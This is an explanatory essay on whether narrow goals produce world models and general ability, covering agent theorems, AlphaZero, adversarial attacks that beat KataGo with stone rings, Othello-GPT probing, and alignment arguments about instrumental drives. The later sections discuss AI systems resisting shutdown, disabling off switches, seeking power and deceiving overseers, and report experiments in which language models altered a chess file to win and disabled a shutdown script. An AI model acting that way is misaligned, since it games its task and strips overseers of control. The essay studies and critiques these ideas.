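Real foragers rarely see everything that matters to them, and Richens and colleagues left open what their theorem would mean for such agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of their world.

The result is weaker for agents that can choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin before its first step always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, so it meets the standard for δ = 0.5 even if it knows nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires δ < 0.5. He also proves that the simpler bets on runs of openings or failures are enough for agents that do not choose at random.

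The theorem also holds in partly visible worlds, though the result is stranger. In complete darkness, the robot can't tell where it is or whether the door has opened. With no time limit, it can wander at random and will eventually have pushed the door 100 times, so it may achieve its goal without ever knowing it. But it still has to choose its first step, and it needs the 70 per cent figure to choose well. The theorem doesn't explain how a robot in the dark could have learned that number.

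Cifuentes points out that the result depends on defining goals by what really happens. If the goals concern only what the robot can observe, and everything looks the same to it, a perfect robot doesn't need to know anything about the door. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) takes a different approach to partly visible worlds, based on bets about future observations. He also requires the agent to do well only on average, not on every goal. He shows when an agent must have a memory.

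For example, suppose a door normally opens 90 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent if a caretaker has locked it badly. The door looks the same either way, but the robot saw earlier whether the caretaker came. A robot that did not remember this would have to bet the same way in both cases. If the cases are equally common, its chance of success would fall short of the best possible by an average of 44 per cent. Any robot that does better must remember something about the caretaker.

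### The good regulator theorem

In an older theorem, Conant and Ashby (1970, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity under control, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Keeping a room at 20 degrees is a narrow goal, so if the paper's title were true, a single narrow goal could require a model.

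The proof establishes much less. Richens and colleagues explain that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must respond in the same way to the same conditions. Conant and Ashby count this fixed set of responses as a model, but the response could be the same for all conditions. For example, in a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees all year, the best and simplest regulator does nothing whatever the weather, and by this definition it counts as a model of the weather.

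*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes an even harsher criticism by John Wentworth, who writes that Conant and Ashby's claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them.

Nayebi connects this weakness to the result about one-step agents, because a constant response may be enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires several coordinated steps. In *A “good regulator theorem” for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They try to defend the intuition behind the theorem with a different result.

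### An agent with one fixed goal

Richens and colleagues' theorem does not establish the slogan for narrow goals either. Their proof recovers the door's probability by varying the goal's k to find where the robot's choice changes, but with a fixed goal there is only one choice to observe.

Suppose the robot only wants to get through the door. If there is no other way, its best rule is to push until the door opens, whether that happens on 70 per cent of pushes or 7 per cent. But suppose each push takes a minute and the robot could walk around the building in ten minutes. The door takes 1/P minutes to open on average, so the robot should push if P is above 0.1. Its choice now reveals only whether the door opens on more than a tenth of pushes.

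In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much information a perfect agent with a single reward must contain about its world. They consider the goals in the earlier theorem unnatural and use ordinary reward maximisation instead. Their agent is a rule that assigns one action to each state. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ such rules. If all possible worlds are equally likely, each rule is best in an equal share of them. Learning which rule is best therefore provides n × log₂ m bits of information about the world.

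With 20 states and five actions, a perfect agent's rule carries about 46 bits. A full description of the same world requires 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits are too few to record whether each one is high or low. With 1,000 states, the rule carries about 2,300 bits, but the world has almost five million independent probabilities. An agent with one goal needs more knowledge in a richer world, as Silver and colleagues would expect, but that knowledge covers a smaller share of the world.

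These figures depend heavily on treating all worlds as equally likely. The formula gives the same answer for any reward that distinguishes between states, including a reward for lying under a rock. In most randomly generated worlds, staying under the rock would require a different action in each state. On a real beach, the agent only has to keep still, and we learn very little about the beach from knowing that this is its best rule. Real worlds also follow regular laws, so a few facts may predict a great deal.

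### When one goal breaks into many

Silver and colleagues could reply that an agent in a rich world has to pursue many subgoals to earn its single reward. If it has to succeed at enough different subgoals, the theorem might apply to it.

For example, suppose a squirrel gets a nut each time the sticky door opens and has time for 100 pushes a day. It could instead visit a tree whose nuts it can count from a distance. If the number of nuts on the tree varies from day to day between 0 and 100, a squirrel that maximises its food will choose the tree when it holds more than 70 nuts and the door when it holds fewer. The varying supply of nuts has the same effect as varying k, even though the squirrel's goal never changes.

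To apply the theorem to a single-goal agent, Silver and colleagues would have to show that the agent faces enough of these choices over its life. The choices would have to cover many parts of the world, at many levels of difficulty, and involve results that take several steps to reach.

The agent would also have to do well at each type of choice, which success at the overall goal does not guarantee. Suppose the tree holds 90 nuts on 99 days and 40 on the hundredth. A squirrel that always goes to the tree collects 8,950 nuts, while one that knows about the door can expect 8,980. The first squirrel knows nothing about the door but still gets 99.7 per cent of the best possible total, so its poor judgement loses it very little food, as with the berry bushes.

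Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain how a wide range of cognitive abilities arose in nature. An animal that had to solve simple either-or tasks at the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death, would need a world model, and that model could support planning, reasoning and social understanding. They think this might remove the need for special explanations based on group living or uncertain food. But although each task in their proof is simple, the agent must be competent at a whole set of them, and bacteria have survived for billions of years without that competence. An animal could also have a model that supports planning and still not plan.

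Even an agent that met all these conditions might model only part of its world. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must track differences that its goals never test. The squirrel's choices would reflect how often the door opens, because that affects its food, but not which tools in the shed could cut wood.

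## Winning at Go and predicting the next word

Researchers usually have to guess how much intelligence a particular goal requires, and they have guessed both too high and too low. Many expected that winning at chess would take something close to general intelligence, but the programs that beat the world's best players could do nothing else. Hardly anyone expected much from predicting the next word, but systems that learned to do this can also write software, answer legal questions and hold a conversation.

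### What people expected from chess

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes a more specific prediction from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter guessed that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence" and not only chess programs. He thought such a program might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

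Davis wrote his review after world champion Garry Kasparov had won his first match against IBM's Deep Blue. The computer won the rematch in 1997, but Davis already considered Hofstadter's prediction disproved, because a program built on very narrow principles could beat almost anyone. Deep Blue could choose excellent moves, but it could not answer questions such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

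Deep Blue is good evidence that winning at chess does not require general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would learn by trying to win, because people designed its method of evaluating positions by hand. To find that out, we need a program that starts with only the rules.

### How AlphaZero learned from wins and losses

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its only reward came at the end of each game, and was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

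AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate, between −1 and 1, of how the game will end. The search then explores many continuations, favouring moves with high probabilities, moves that lead to positions with high estimates, and moves it has rarely tried. AlphaZero chooses its move based on how often the search tried each one.

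The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network can learn from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a pawn move a probability of 60 per cent and a knight move 10 per cent. The search discovers that the pawn move loses a piece four moves later, and it ends up spending 70 per cent of its tries on the knight move. Training then pushes the network's probability for the knight move towards 70 per cent, so the next search starts from a better guess. Formally, training adjusts the network to reduce

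$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. π is the share of the search's tries given to each move and p is the network's probability for each move, so the middle term is smallest when the two match. The last term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large. If the network's estimate was 0.6 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. If the player won, it is 0.16. Training reduces this error for positions throughout the game, so one result at the end can improve the network's judgement of an opening move.

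Because AlphaZero plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, as the hiders' and seekers' opponents did. It started from random play and, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, overtook Stockfish, which was the world-champion chess program at the time. The fully trained version won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, so it relied much more on how well it evaluated each position.

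### Why its abilities stayed on the board

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to study what AlphaZero had learned. Probes are small programs that try to predict a human chess concept from a network's internal numbers. They found many such concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Early in training, the network's estimates depended mostly on material, the total worth of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility, a player's freedom to move their pieces, mattered only later. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero also discovered the twelve most common human openings by itself.

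The results suggest that a win-or-lose signal produced a good deal of chess knowledge that nobody had rewarded directly, although a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept. Some of that knowledge may go beyond what people know. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack. It also reported, based on work with four top grandmasters, that people can learn to understand and apply some of AlphaZero's concepts by studying example positions.

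All of this knowledge was about the game. AlphaZero's input describes the pieces and its output is a move, so it had no way to learn about tides, tools or people, and knowing about them would not have helped it win. The pebble collector could gain by persuading a farmer to lend it a cart, but persuasion is no use to AlphaZero because it plays only against itself.

A huge number of possible situations doesn't change this. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, puts the number of states at about 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi, but every state in each game is an arrangement of pieces under the same fixed rules. The textbook also calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. The general part is the learning algorithm, which people designed. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot take a Go board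 as input.

### The rings that Go programs misjudge

Even in a single game, a program can win without learning ideas that people consider basic. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. They capture a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learns much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any human.

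In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

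The adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. But the adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. The researcher even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

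KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. Later versions could beat the original adversary, but after more training the adversary won again with slightly different rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence and tried two others. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained a new adversary against each defended program. In the games summarised below, the defended programs searched 65,536 positions per move.

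| Defence | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries won by capturing rings. The first two programs coped well with the rings they had practised on, but not with rings of a different size or with different stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, and even a novice can easily learn to defend against all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent the shape. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent shares its strengths and weaknesses may never meet positions that expose its mistakes.

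Human players may have similar gaps, but these would be hard to find. The adversary's training took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, and nobody can practise for that long against a person whose play never changes. Still, a person who has lost to one ring of stones can understand why and watch for others, whereas KataGo trained against many rings and still lost to the next variation.

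This gap could persist because KataGo's reward did not depend on closing it. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. KataGo could beat nearly every opponent it was likely to meet without understanding rings, but it would have needed to understand them to beat every possible opponent. As with the forager that had no memory, the abilities the goal requires depend on the level of success.

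### Judging a goal by how people reach it

In 1958, the only good chess players were people, who play chess with the same memory, planning and imagination that they use for everything else. Their play was evidence only of how people win, though it was natural to conclude that chess needs these abilities. No person could play by examining 70 million positions a second.

Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter as saying that we learn nothing about how people play chess from Deep Blue's success. He may well be right, but if he is, his prediction failed because a program did not have to play like a person to win.

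Davis defends a deeper part of Hofstadter's view. Kasparov won the first match by stepping back from the individual moves, finding where Deep Blue was weak and exploiting it. Davis thinks a reasoner who can do this is immeasurably more adaptable than one who cannot. The human victories over KataGo partly support him. Once people understood the idea behind the ring, they could use it against several different programs, but another program had found the weakness for them.

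The same habit can lead us to underestimate what a goal requires. People easily finish each other's sentences, so predicting the next word can seem to require little skill.

### What predicting text rewards

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or part of a word, that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and adjusts the network to make that word more likely.

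Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known argument that this simple task is demanding. He said in 2023 that predicting text well means understanding the reality that produced it, including the people who wrote it and their thoughts and feelings. One of his examples was a detective novel that is about to reveal the criminal's name. To predict the name, a system has to follow the plot and solve the case. Patel similarly told Sutton that a system would have to build a world model to imitate the trillions of words on the internet.

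Training would reward a model only slightly for solving the case. A standard penalty for a prediction is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, measured in bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. With ten equally likely suspects, a model that cannot solve the case gives the right name a probability of 0.1, for a penalty of 3.3 bits. A model that is 90 per cent sure of the right name has a penalty of only 0.15 bits. If the novel has 100,000 words and the average penalty is 3 bits per word, the total is 300,000 bits. Solving the case would therefore reduce the total penalty by about 0.001 per cent.

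So the best possible predictor would have to be a good detective, as Sutskever says, but a predictor can do very well without being one. The small reward for detective skill can still matter over a long training run, because once a network has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, it can improve only by learning harder things. These include following an argument or a person's motives, which helps with many texts besides detective novels.

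### A board hidden in a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether prediction alone can lead a network to represent what lies behind its data. They used Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on each square, because a disc placed on move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 40.

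The network, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves, with each square given as one of 60 arbitrary labels. The lists included neither the rules nor any indication that the squares formed a board. Its training also didn't reward playing well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) contrasts its objective of predicting valid next moves with AlphaZero's objective of winning.

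Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. In games it had never seen, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this. The researchers trained another network only on games that began with three of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

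Li and colleagues then used probes to read the board from the network's internal numbers. The best probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for probes of an untrained network. To check whether Othello-GPT used this information, they altered the internal numbers until the probe's output showed a disc of the opposite colour on one square. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is stronger evidence than the AlphaZero probes provide, because it shows that the representation affects the network's predictions.

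In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. So in Othello, learning to predict moves can produce an internal representation of the board that nobody supplied. Near-perfect prediction may come close to requiring such a representation, because the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs.

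### Streets that do not exist

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a different result in a larger and messier world, the streets of New York. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained models on taxi routes, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. The models gave good directions for new trips, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map those directions implied, it was incoherent and included streets that do not exist.

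One of their tests uses two routes that reach the same junction on the way to the same destination. The same continuations should be possible whichever route the taxi took. A model trained on random routes scored 100 per cent when the researchers considered only the next turn, but 50 per cent when they considered longer continuations.

Predicting a legal next turn is an easy test because many junctions allow the same turns. Suppose a model confuses two junctions where a taxi can go either left or right. Its next turn will be legal at either one, but three turns later it may choose a turn that would be legal only if the taxi had started at the other junction.

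Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT by replacing some of their predicted moves with other legal moves. The version trained on random games still produced almost perfect games. The other version, which Li and colleagues had trained on human championship games, failed immediately. Experts seldom make foolish moves, so their games contain few examples of what is legal afterwards. This lack of variety may explain only part of the failure, because the championship version learned from about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million random games for the other. The blind navigators trained in a single house failed in a similar way when they entered a new one.

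### Predicting orbits without gravity

Astronomers could predict the positions of the planets long before Isaac Newton explained their motion by gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), also by Vafa and colleagues, asks whether a model that has learned to predict orbits has also learned Newton's law.

The researchers gave the trained model a few examples of a new task, working out the forces on the planets, and examined how it filled in the rest. A model that had learned the law of gravity should favour answers that agree with it, even after so few examples. This model predicted orbits well, but the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law. It behaved as though it had learned separate rules of thumb for particular tasks.

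A simplified solar system shows how this can happen. The Earth moves about 0.99 degrees around the Sun each day, and Mars about 0.52 degrees. Anyone who knows these two numbers and the sizes of the orbits can predict roughly where both planets will be next week, without any idea of force. One can also calculate from these numbers that the Sun pulls on a kilogram of Mars only about 43 per cent as strongly as on a kilogram of the Earth, but that requires knowing how force relates to motion, which the predictions do not. Someone with only the list of daily movements also couldn't predict how fast a third planet would move at a new distance.

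The Othello models in the same study had a similar limitation. On new tasks, they tended to rely on which moves were legal next. Two boards can differ in many squares and still allow the same next moves, so the legal moves are a poor substitute for knowing the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also reports that models that did better on its tests did better at new tasks that depended on the same underlying world. A flaw that hardly affects prediction can therefore greatly affect how well a model transfers to new tasks.

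These studies don't refute Sutskever's argument as a claim about perfect prediction of every possible text. But a real network learns from a limited set of examples, and its score is an average over them. If a shortcut works on nearly all of those examples, training does little to replace it. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out such shortcuts either, because it applies to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals.

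### Is prediction a goal?

Sutton objects that predicting the next word is not a goal. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that language models lack one. When Patel suggested that their goal was to predict the next word, Sutton answered, "It doesn't change the world." A network that predicts a word has no influence on which word comes next. Patel conceded that next-word prediction was not a goal about the external world.

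Next-word prediction fits part of the definition used for the berry agent, since the network gets a score at each step. But the berry agent's actions change what happens next, because it can empty a bush or scare off a thief. During training, the network's predictions don't change how the text continues.

Sutton also said that language models make no real predictions about the world, because nothing that happens after they speak surprises them or causes them to change. Patel replied that next-word prediction does involve making a prediction and then updating on the surprise. They were partly talking about different stages, since mistakes change the network during training, but it normally stays fixed once people are using it. Patel pointed out, though, that a model working on a mathematics problem can still recognise that its approach is wrong and start again.

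If Sutton is right that acting is essential, systems that act should have better models of their worlds than systems that only predict. The evidence from games is mixed. Acting would have helped the network that learned from championship games, because it could have tried foolish moves and found out which moves were legal afterwards. But the network that learned from random games coped with detours without ever acting, because its data contained many strange positions. KataGo chose every move in its practice games and still misjudged rings, probably because its own play so rarely produced them. In these cases, the variety of positions a system trained on seems to have mattered more than whether it acted.

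### Where the breadth came from

Othello-GPT has the same general design as the large language models that hold conversations, and it also learned by predicting what comes next. It can produce Othello moves because it was trained on lists of them, and a similar network trained on taxi routes gives directions. The same objective leads to a system that can explain chemistry, draft a contract and console a friend only when the data are a vast collection of human writing. Large language models are also far bigger networks, but a network trained only on Othello would not learn chemistry at any size.

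Human writing records people planning, bargaining, comforting and deceiving each other in pursuit of many different goals. A network that learns to predict this writing can learn to do these things too, without having had any of those goals. Sutton told Patel that language models mimic people, and that it is the people who have a model of the world.

A defender of the reward-is-enough hypothesis could count the text as a rich environment and prediction as the single goal. This is partly fair, because training on that one goal did give a network many different abilities. But the text is a record of intelligence that already existed, so this success does not show that a narrow goal can produce intelligence where there is none to learn from, as on a beach with nothing but pebbles.

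Prediction is also only part of how developers train the broad systems of 2026. They then use reinforcement learning on many tasks, including mathematics and programming. The breadth of such a system can't be attributed to a single objective, because developers trained it on many and chose them to cover the abilities they wanted.

Patel and Sutton disagreed about how far this second stage could go. Patel argued that a model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad did have a goal, to get the problems right, and he asked why the method would not extend to other fields. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he regarded mathematics as closer to calculation, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn from experience what its actions will do.

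Patel argues for starting with human text because it lets a system get some answers right from the beginning, which gives reward something to reinforce. The pebble collector's cart shows how large that advantage could be. Acting at random, the collector would get all ten choices right about once in 9.8 million attempts. If it had read about carts and got each choice right 90 per cent of the time, it would succeed about once in three attempts. Reward could then teach it to build better carts, but the idea of a cart would have come from the people who wrote about them.

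## The coffee robot and the paperclip maker

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, also use simple-goal examples. They imagine an agent that already has great abilities, give it a harmless-sounding goal, and work out how it would behave, whereas the squirrel and pebble collector examples start with a goal and are used to work out which abilities it requires.

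### Chess, paperclips and coffee

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours, because they serve the robot's goal. Being turned off is almost the worst outcome for that goal, since the robot could then play no chess, and extra computing power would help it play better.

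The robot would also protect its goal. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), it would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The wording of the goal also matters. Omohundro points out in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a robot whose goal is to maximize its recorded count of wins can stop playing and just raise the number.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or maximise the number of paperclips. The paperclip maker became the best known. Making paperclips takes metal and energy that people want for other things, and people might switch the machine off. A capable enough paperclip maker would therefore have reason to take resources from people and to deceive or disarm them,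 even if it bore them no ill will.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the argument with a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

Staying switched on, gaining resources and influencing people are instrumental subgoals here, which the agent pursues only because they help with something else. Bostrom is more cautious about them than Omohundro. He argues that they would be useful for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation matters only if the goal extends into the future and the agent could still act on it then. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any one machine, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal.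 An agent might even change its own goals, for instance by coming to value keeping its promises so that others will trade with it.

Whether a coffee robot should disable its off switch depends on the errand. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering coffee, minus 0.05 for each minute it takes, and the trip takes five minutes. Disabling the switch takes one more minute, which lowers the reward from 0.75 to 0.70. Doing so is worthwhile only if the chance of someone switching the robot off during the trip is above one in fifteen. If the chance is one per cent, the best plan is to leave the switch alone and get the coffee.

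Suppose the robot has to bring coffee every morning for ten years, and each morning there is a one per cent chance that someone will switch it off for good. It can expect to deliver about 99 coffees out of a possible 3,650. If it takes a minute to disable the switch, it can expect to deliver far more, provided that nobody notices and repairs it. Like building the pebble collector's cart, self-protection takes effort now and helps later, so a long-lived agent has much more reason to bother with it.

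### Almost any goal with almost any intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This is his answer to the objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to care only about paperclips. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The machine can use this skill to make more paperclips, but having it doesn't give the machine a reason to pursue a different goal.

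Bostrom illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

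The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easily anyone could build them.

That last point separates the thesis from the reward-is-enough hypothesis. According to Bostrom, a brilliant machine could have lying under a rock as its only goal, but rewarding a learner for lying under a rock would never produce such a machine. Someone would have to build the intelligence another way and add the goal afterwards. The orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't support the claim that pursuing a simple goal makes an agent intelligent. The coffee argument doesn't either, since the robot in it already understands off switches. The squirrel argument,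 in turn, doesn't show that a capable agent would resist being switched off. A squirrel could need memory and planning to survive the winter without ever having the chance to prevent its death by deceiving anyone.

If both arguments are right, however, the combination is more worrying than either alone. Training hard on one simple goal could produce broad ability, and an agent with that ability and goal would have reason to gain resources and resist correction. *Reward is enough* presents the pebble collector's progress from beachcombing to running a corporation as a success. *Scalar reward is not enough* calls the example strikingly similar to the paperclip maker, and criticises Silver and colleagues for advocating the development of general AI without discussing safety.

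Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who co-wrote the paper, made the same comparison in a post for alignment researchers. They recommend giving an agent separate rewards for its main task and for things such as safety, legality and social norms. Adding a penalty to a single reward is less reliable, because a pebble collector that loses 1,000 points for injuring someone will still injure someone to gain 1,001 pebbles. An agent with separate rewards can follow a rule such as "collect pebbles only while the risk of injury stays below this level."

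*Scalar reward is not enough* adds an example that involves no disaster. Programs that trade home-generated electricity for households might learn to bluff in their bids because it saves their owners money. Bluffing, one of the squirrel's six abilities, is a fault in this case.

Separate rewards help only with harms that someone thought to list. *Scalar reward is not enough* suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar conflict, such as a parrot loose in an automated factory, should ask a person or shut down safely. But this assumes that the agent lets people overrule it, which the coffee example puts in doubt. The paper concedes that a superintelligent system might be motivated and able to deceive its overseers.

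### Can a chess program think about its plug?

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person and has never tried to stop anyone from switching it off. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University website, argues that this is because a chess program searches only through positions and moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power would not let it look for ways to win that involve electricity or people.

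That is right about AlphaZero, whose possible actions are all chess moves. But in his talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system more broadly, as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to achieve its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) still reasons from how being turned off would affect the player's chess, so the player must be able to represent that event and respond to it.

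Language models that can operate a computer come closer to his robot. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research told several of them to beat Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero had overtaken. Some of the models sometimes tried to win by altering the file that recorded the position. In another Palisade experiment that year, models solving math problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut down the computer before they finished.

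These results show that a task as simple as winning at chess can lead a system to act outside the game when it is able to, but they don't establish that the task produced this ability. The models had learned about files and scripts from human text, and perhaps also the idea of a machine that resists shutdown, so the task may only have led them to use abilities and ideas they already had. How often the models interfered with the shutdown also depended strongly on how the researchers phrased their instructions.

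### How many goals favour staying on?

Turner and colleagues expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a robot can end the day in one of ten states. If it lets someone switch it off, it ends up "off". If it stays on, it can choose among the other nine, such as "coffee on the desk" or "window open". If the ten states are given different rewards at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that one of those nine has the highest reward, which makes staying on the best plan.

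Their theorems generalise this to worlds with the right kind of symmetry, where one choice keeps open every option that another does and more. Any reward can be shuffled so that each state's reward goes to some other state. For most of the shuffled versions, an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present does best by keeping its options open. This holds even if the robot doesn't value power or survival.

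The result describes the best possible behaviour under most rewards, which is far from describing any actual robot. Designers don't choose rewards at random, and they can deliberately choose one of the exceptions, such as "Be off by nine o'clock". The count also depends on the situation. If switching the robot off left its owner free to bring about twenty different results that affected the robot's reward, staying on might no longer keep more options open. And a trained agent may do well without behaving optimally, as most of the foragers and game players in earlier examples did. A 2022 follow-up paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli covers many suboptimal ways of choosing, but it still counts possible goals and doesn't show which of them training will produce.

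In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines Bostrom's list of subgoals. He also imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices it is more likely to make than chance would suggest. He finds that the agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later.

A simple choice illustrates the first tendency. If a robot can choose tea, coffee, or a coin toss between them, the toss is never better than both drinks, whatever the robot likes. The third tendency is consistent with Turner and colleagues' findings. But Gallow finds no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources. He concludes that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably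 cause a catastrophe.

This is a fair criticism of arguments that infer disaster from a claim about "most goals", since a tendency can be real and still very small. It has less force against the coffee robot example, because we know the robot's goal and don't have to average over random desires to see that it can't deliver coffee while it is off. We also need to know how long the task lasts, how likely an interruption is, and whether the robot can do anything about it.

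### Services, thermostats and tidy houses

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs to build such a robot. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that AI could become highly capable as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might plan a route through the office, another might recognise cups, and a third might design better services. Each produces its result and stops. A service that has ten seconds to plan a route gains nothing by making sure it still exists next year. Together, the services could do everything people want from a general intelligence, without any agent that pursues long-term goals.

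If Drexler is right, the squirrel argument fails for machines at its last step, where it moves from many abilities to one general agent. An animal must have all its abilities in one brain, but an office can get the abilities it needs from separate systems.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists reasons why an agent might still do better than a person using such tools. An agent can consider its final goal in every part of its work, whereas a tool has information only about its own part. Using one's own ability is also smoother than picking up a tool, as when someone good at mental arithmetic shops in a supermarket. But Grace thinks this second advantage matters mainly for quick, small tasks, since the effort of fetching a calculator is negligible for a large financial decision.

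Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, also doubts that systems that pursue goals must do so single-mindedly. A thermostat pushes a room towards 20 degrees. A better one might also open and close the windows. The most extreme version would rebuild the house, fund research and found a mining empire, all to keep the room at 20 degrees. Every real system falls short of that extreme, because the calculations needed to maximise perfectly are too hard.

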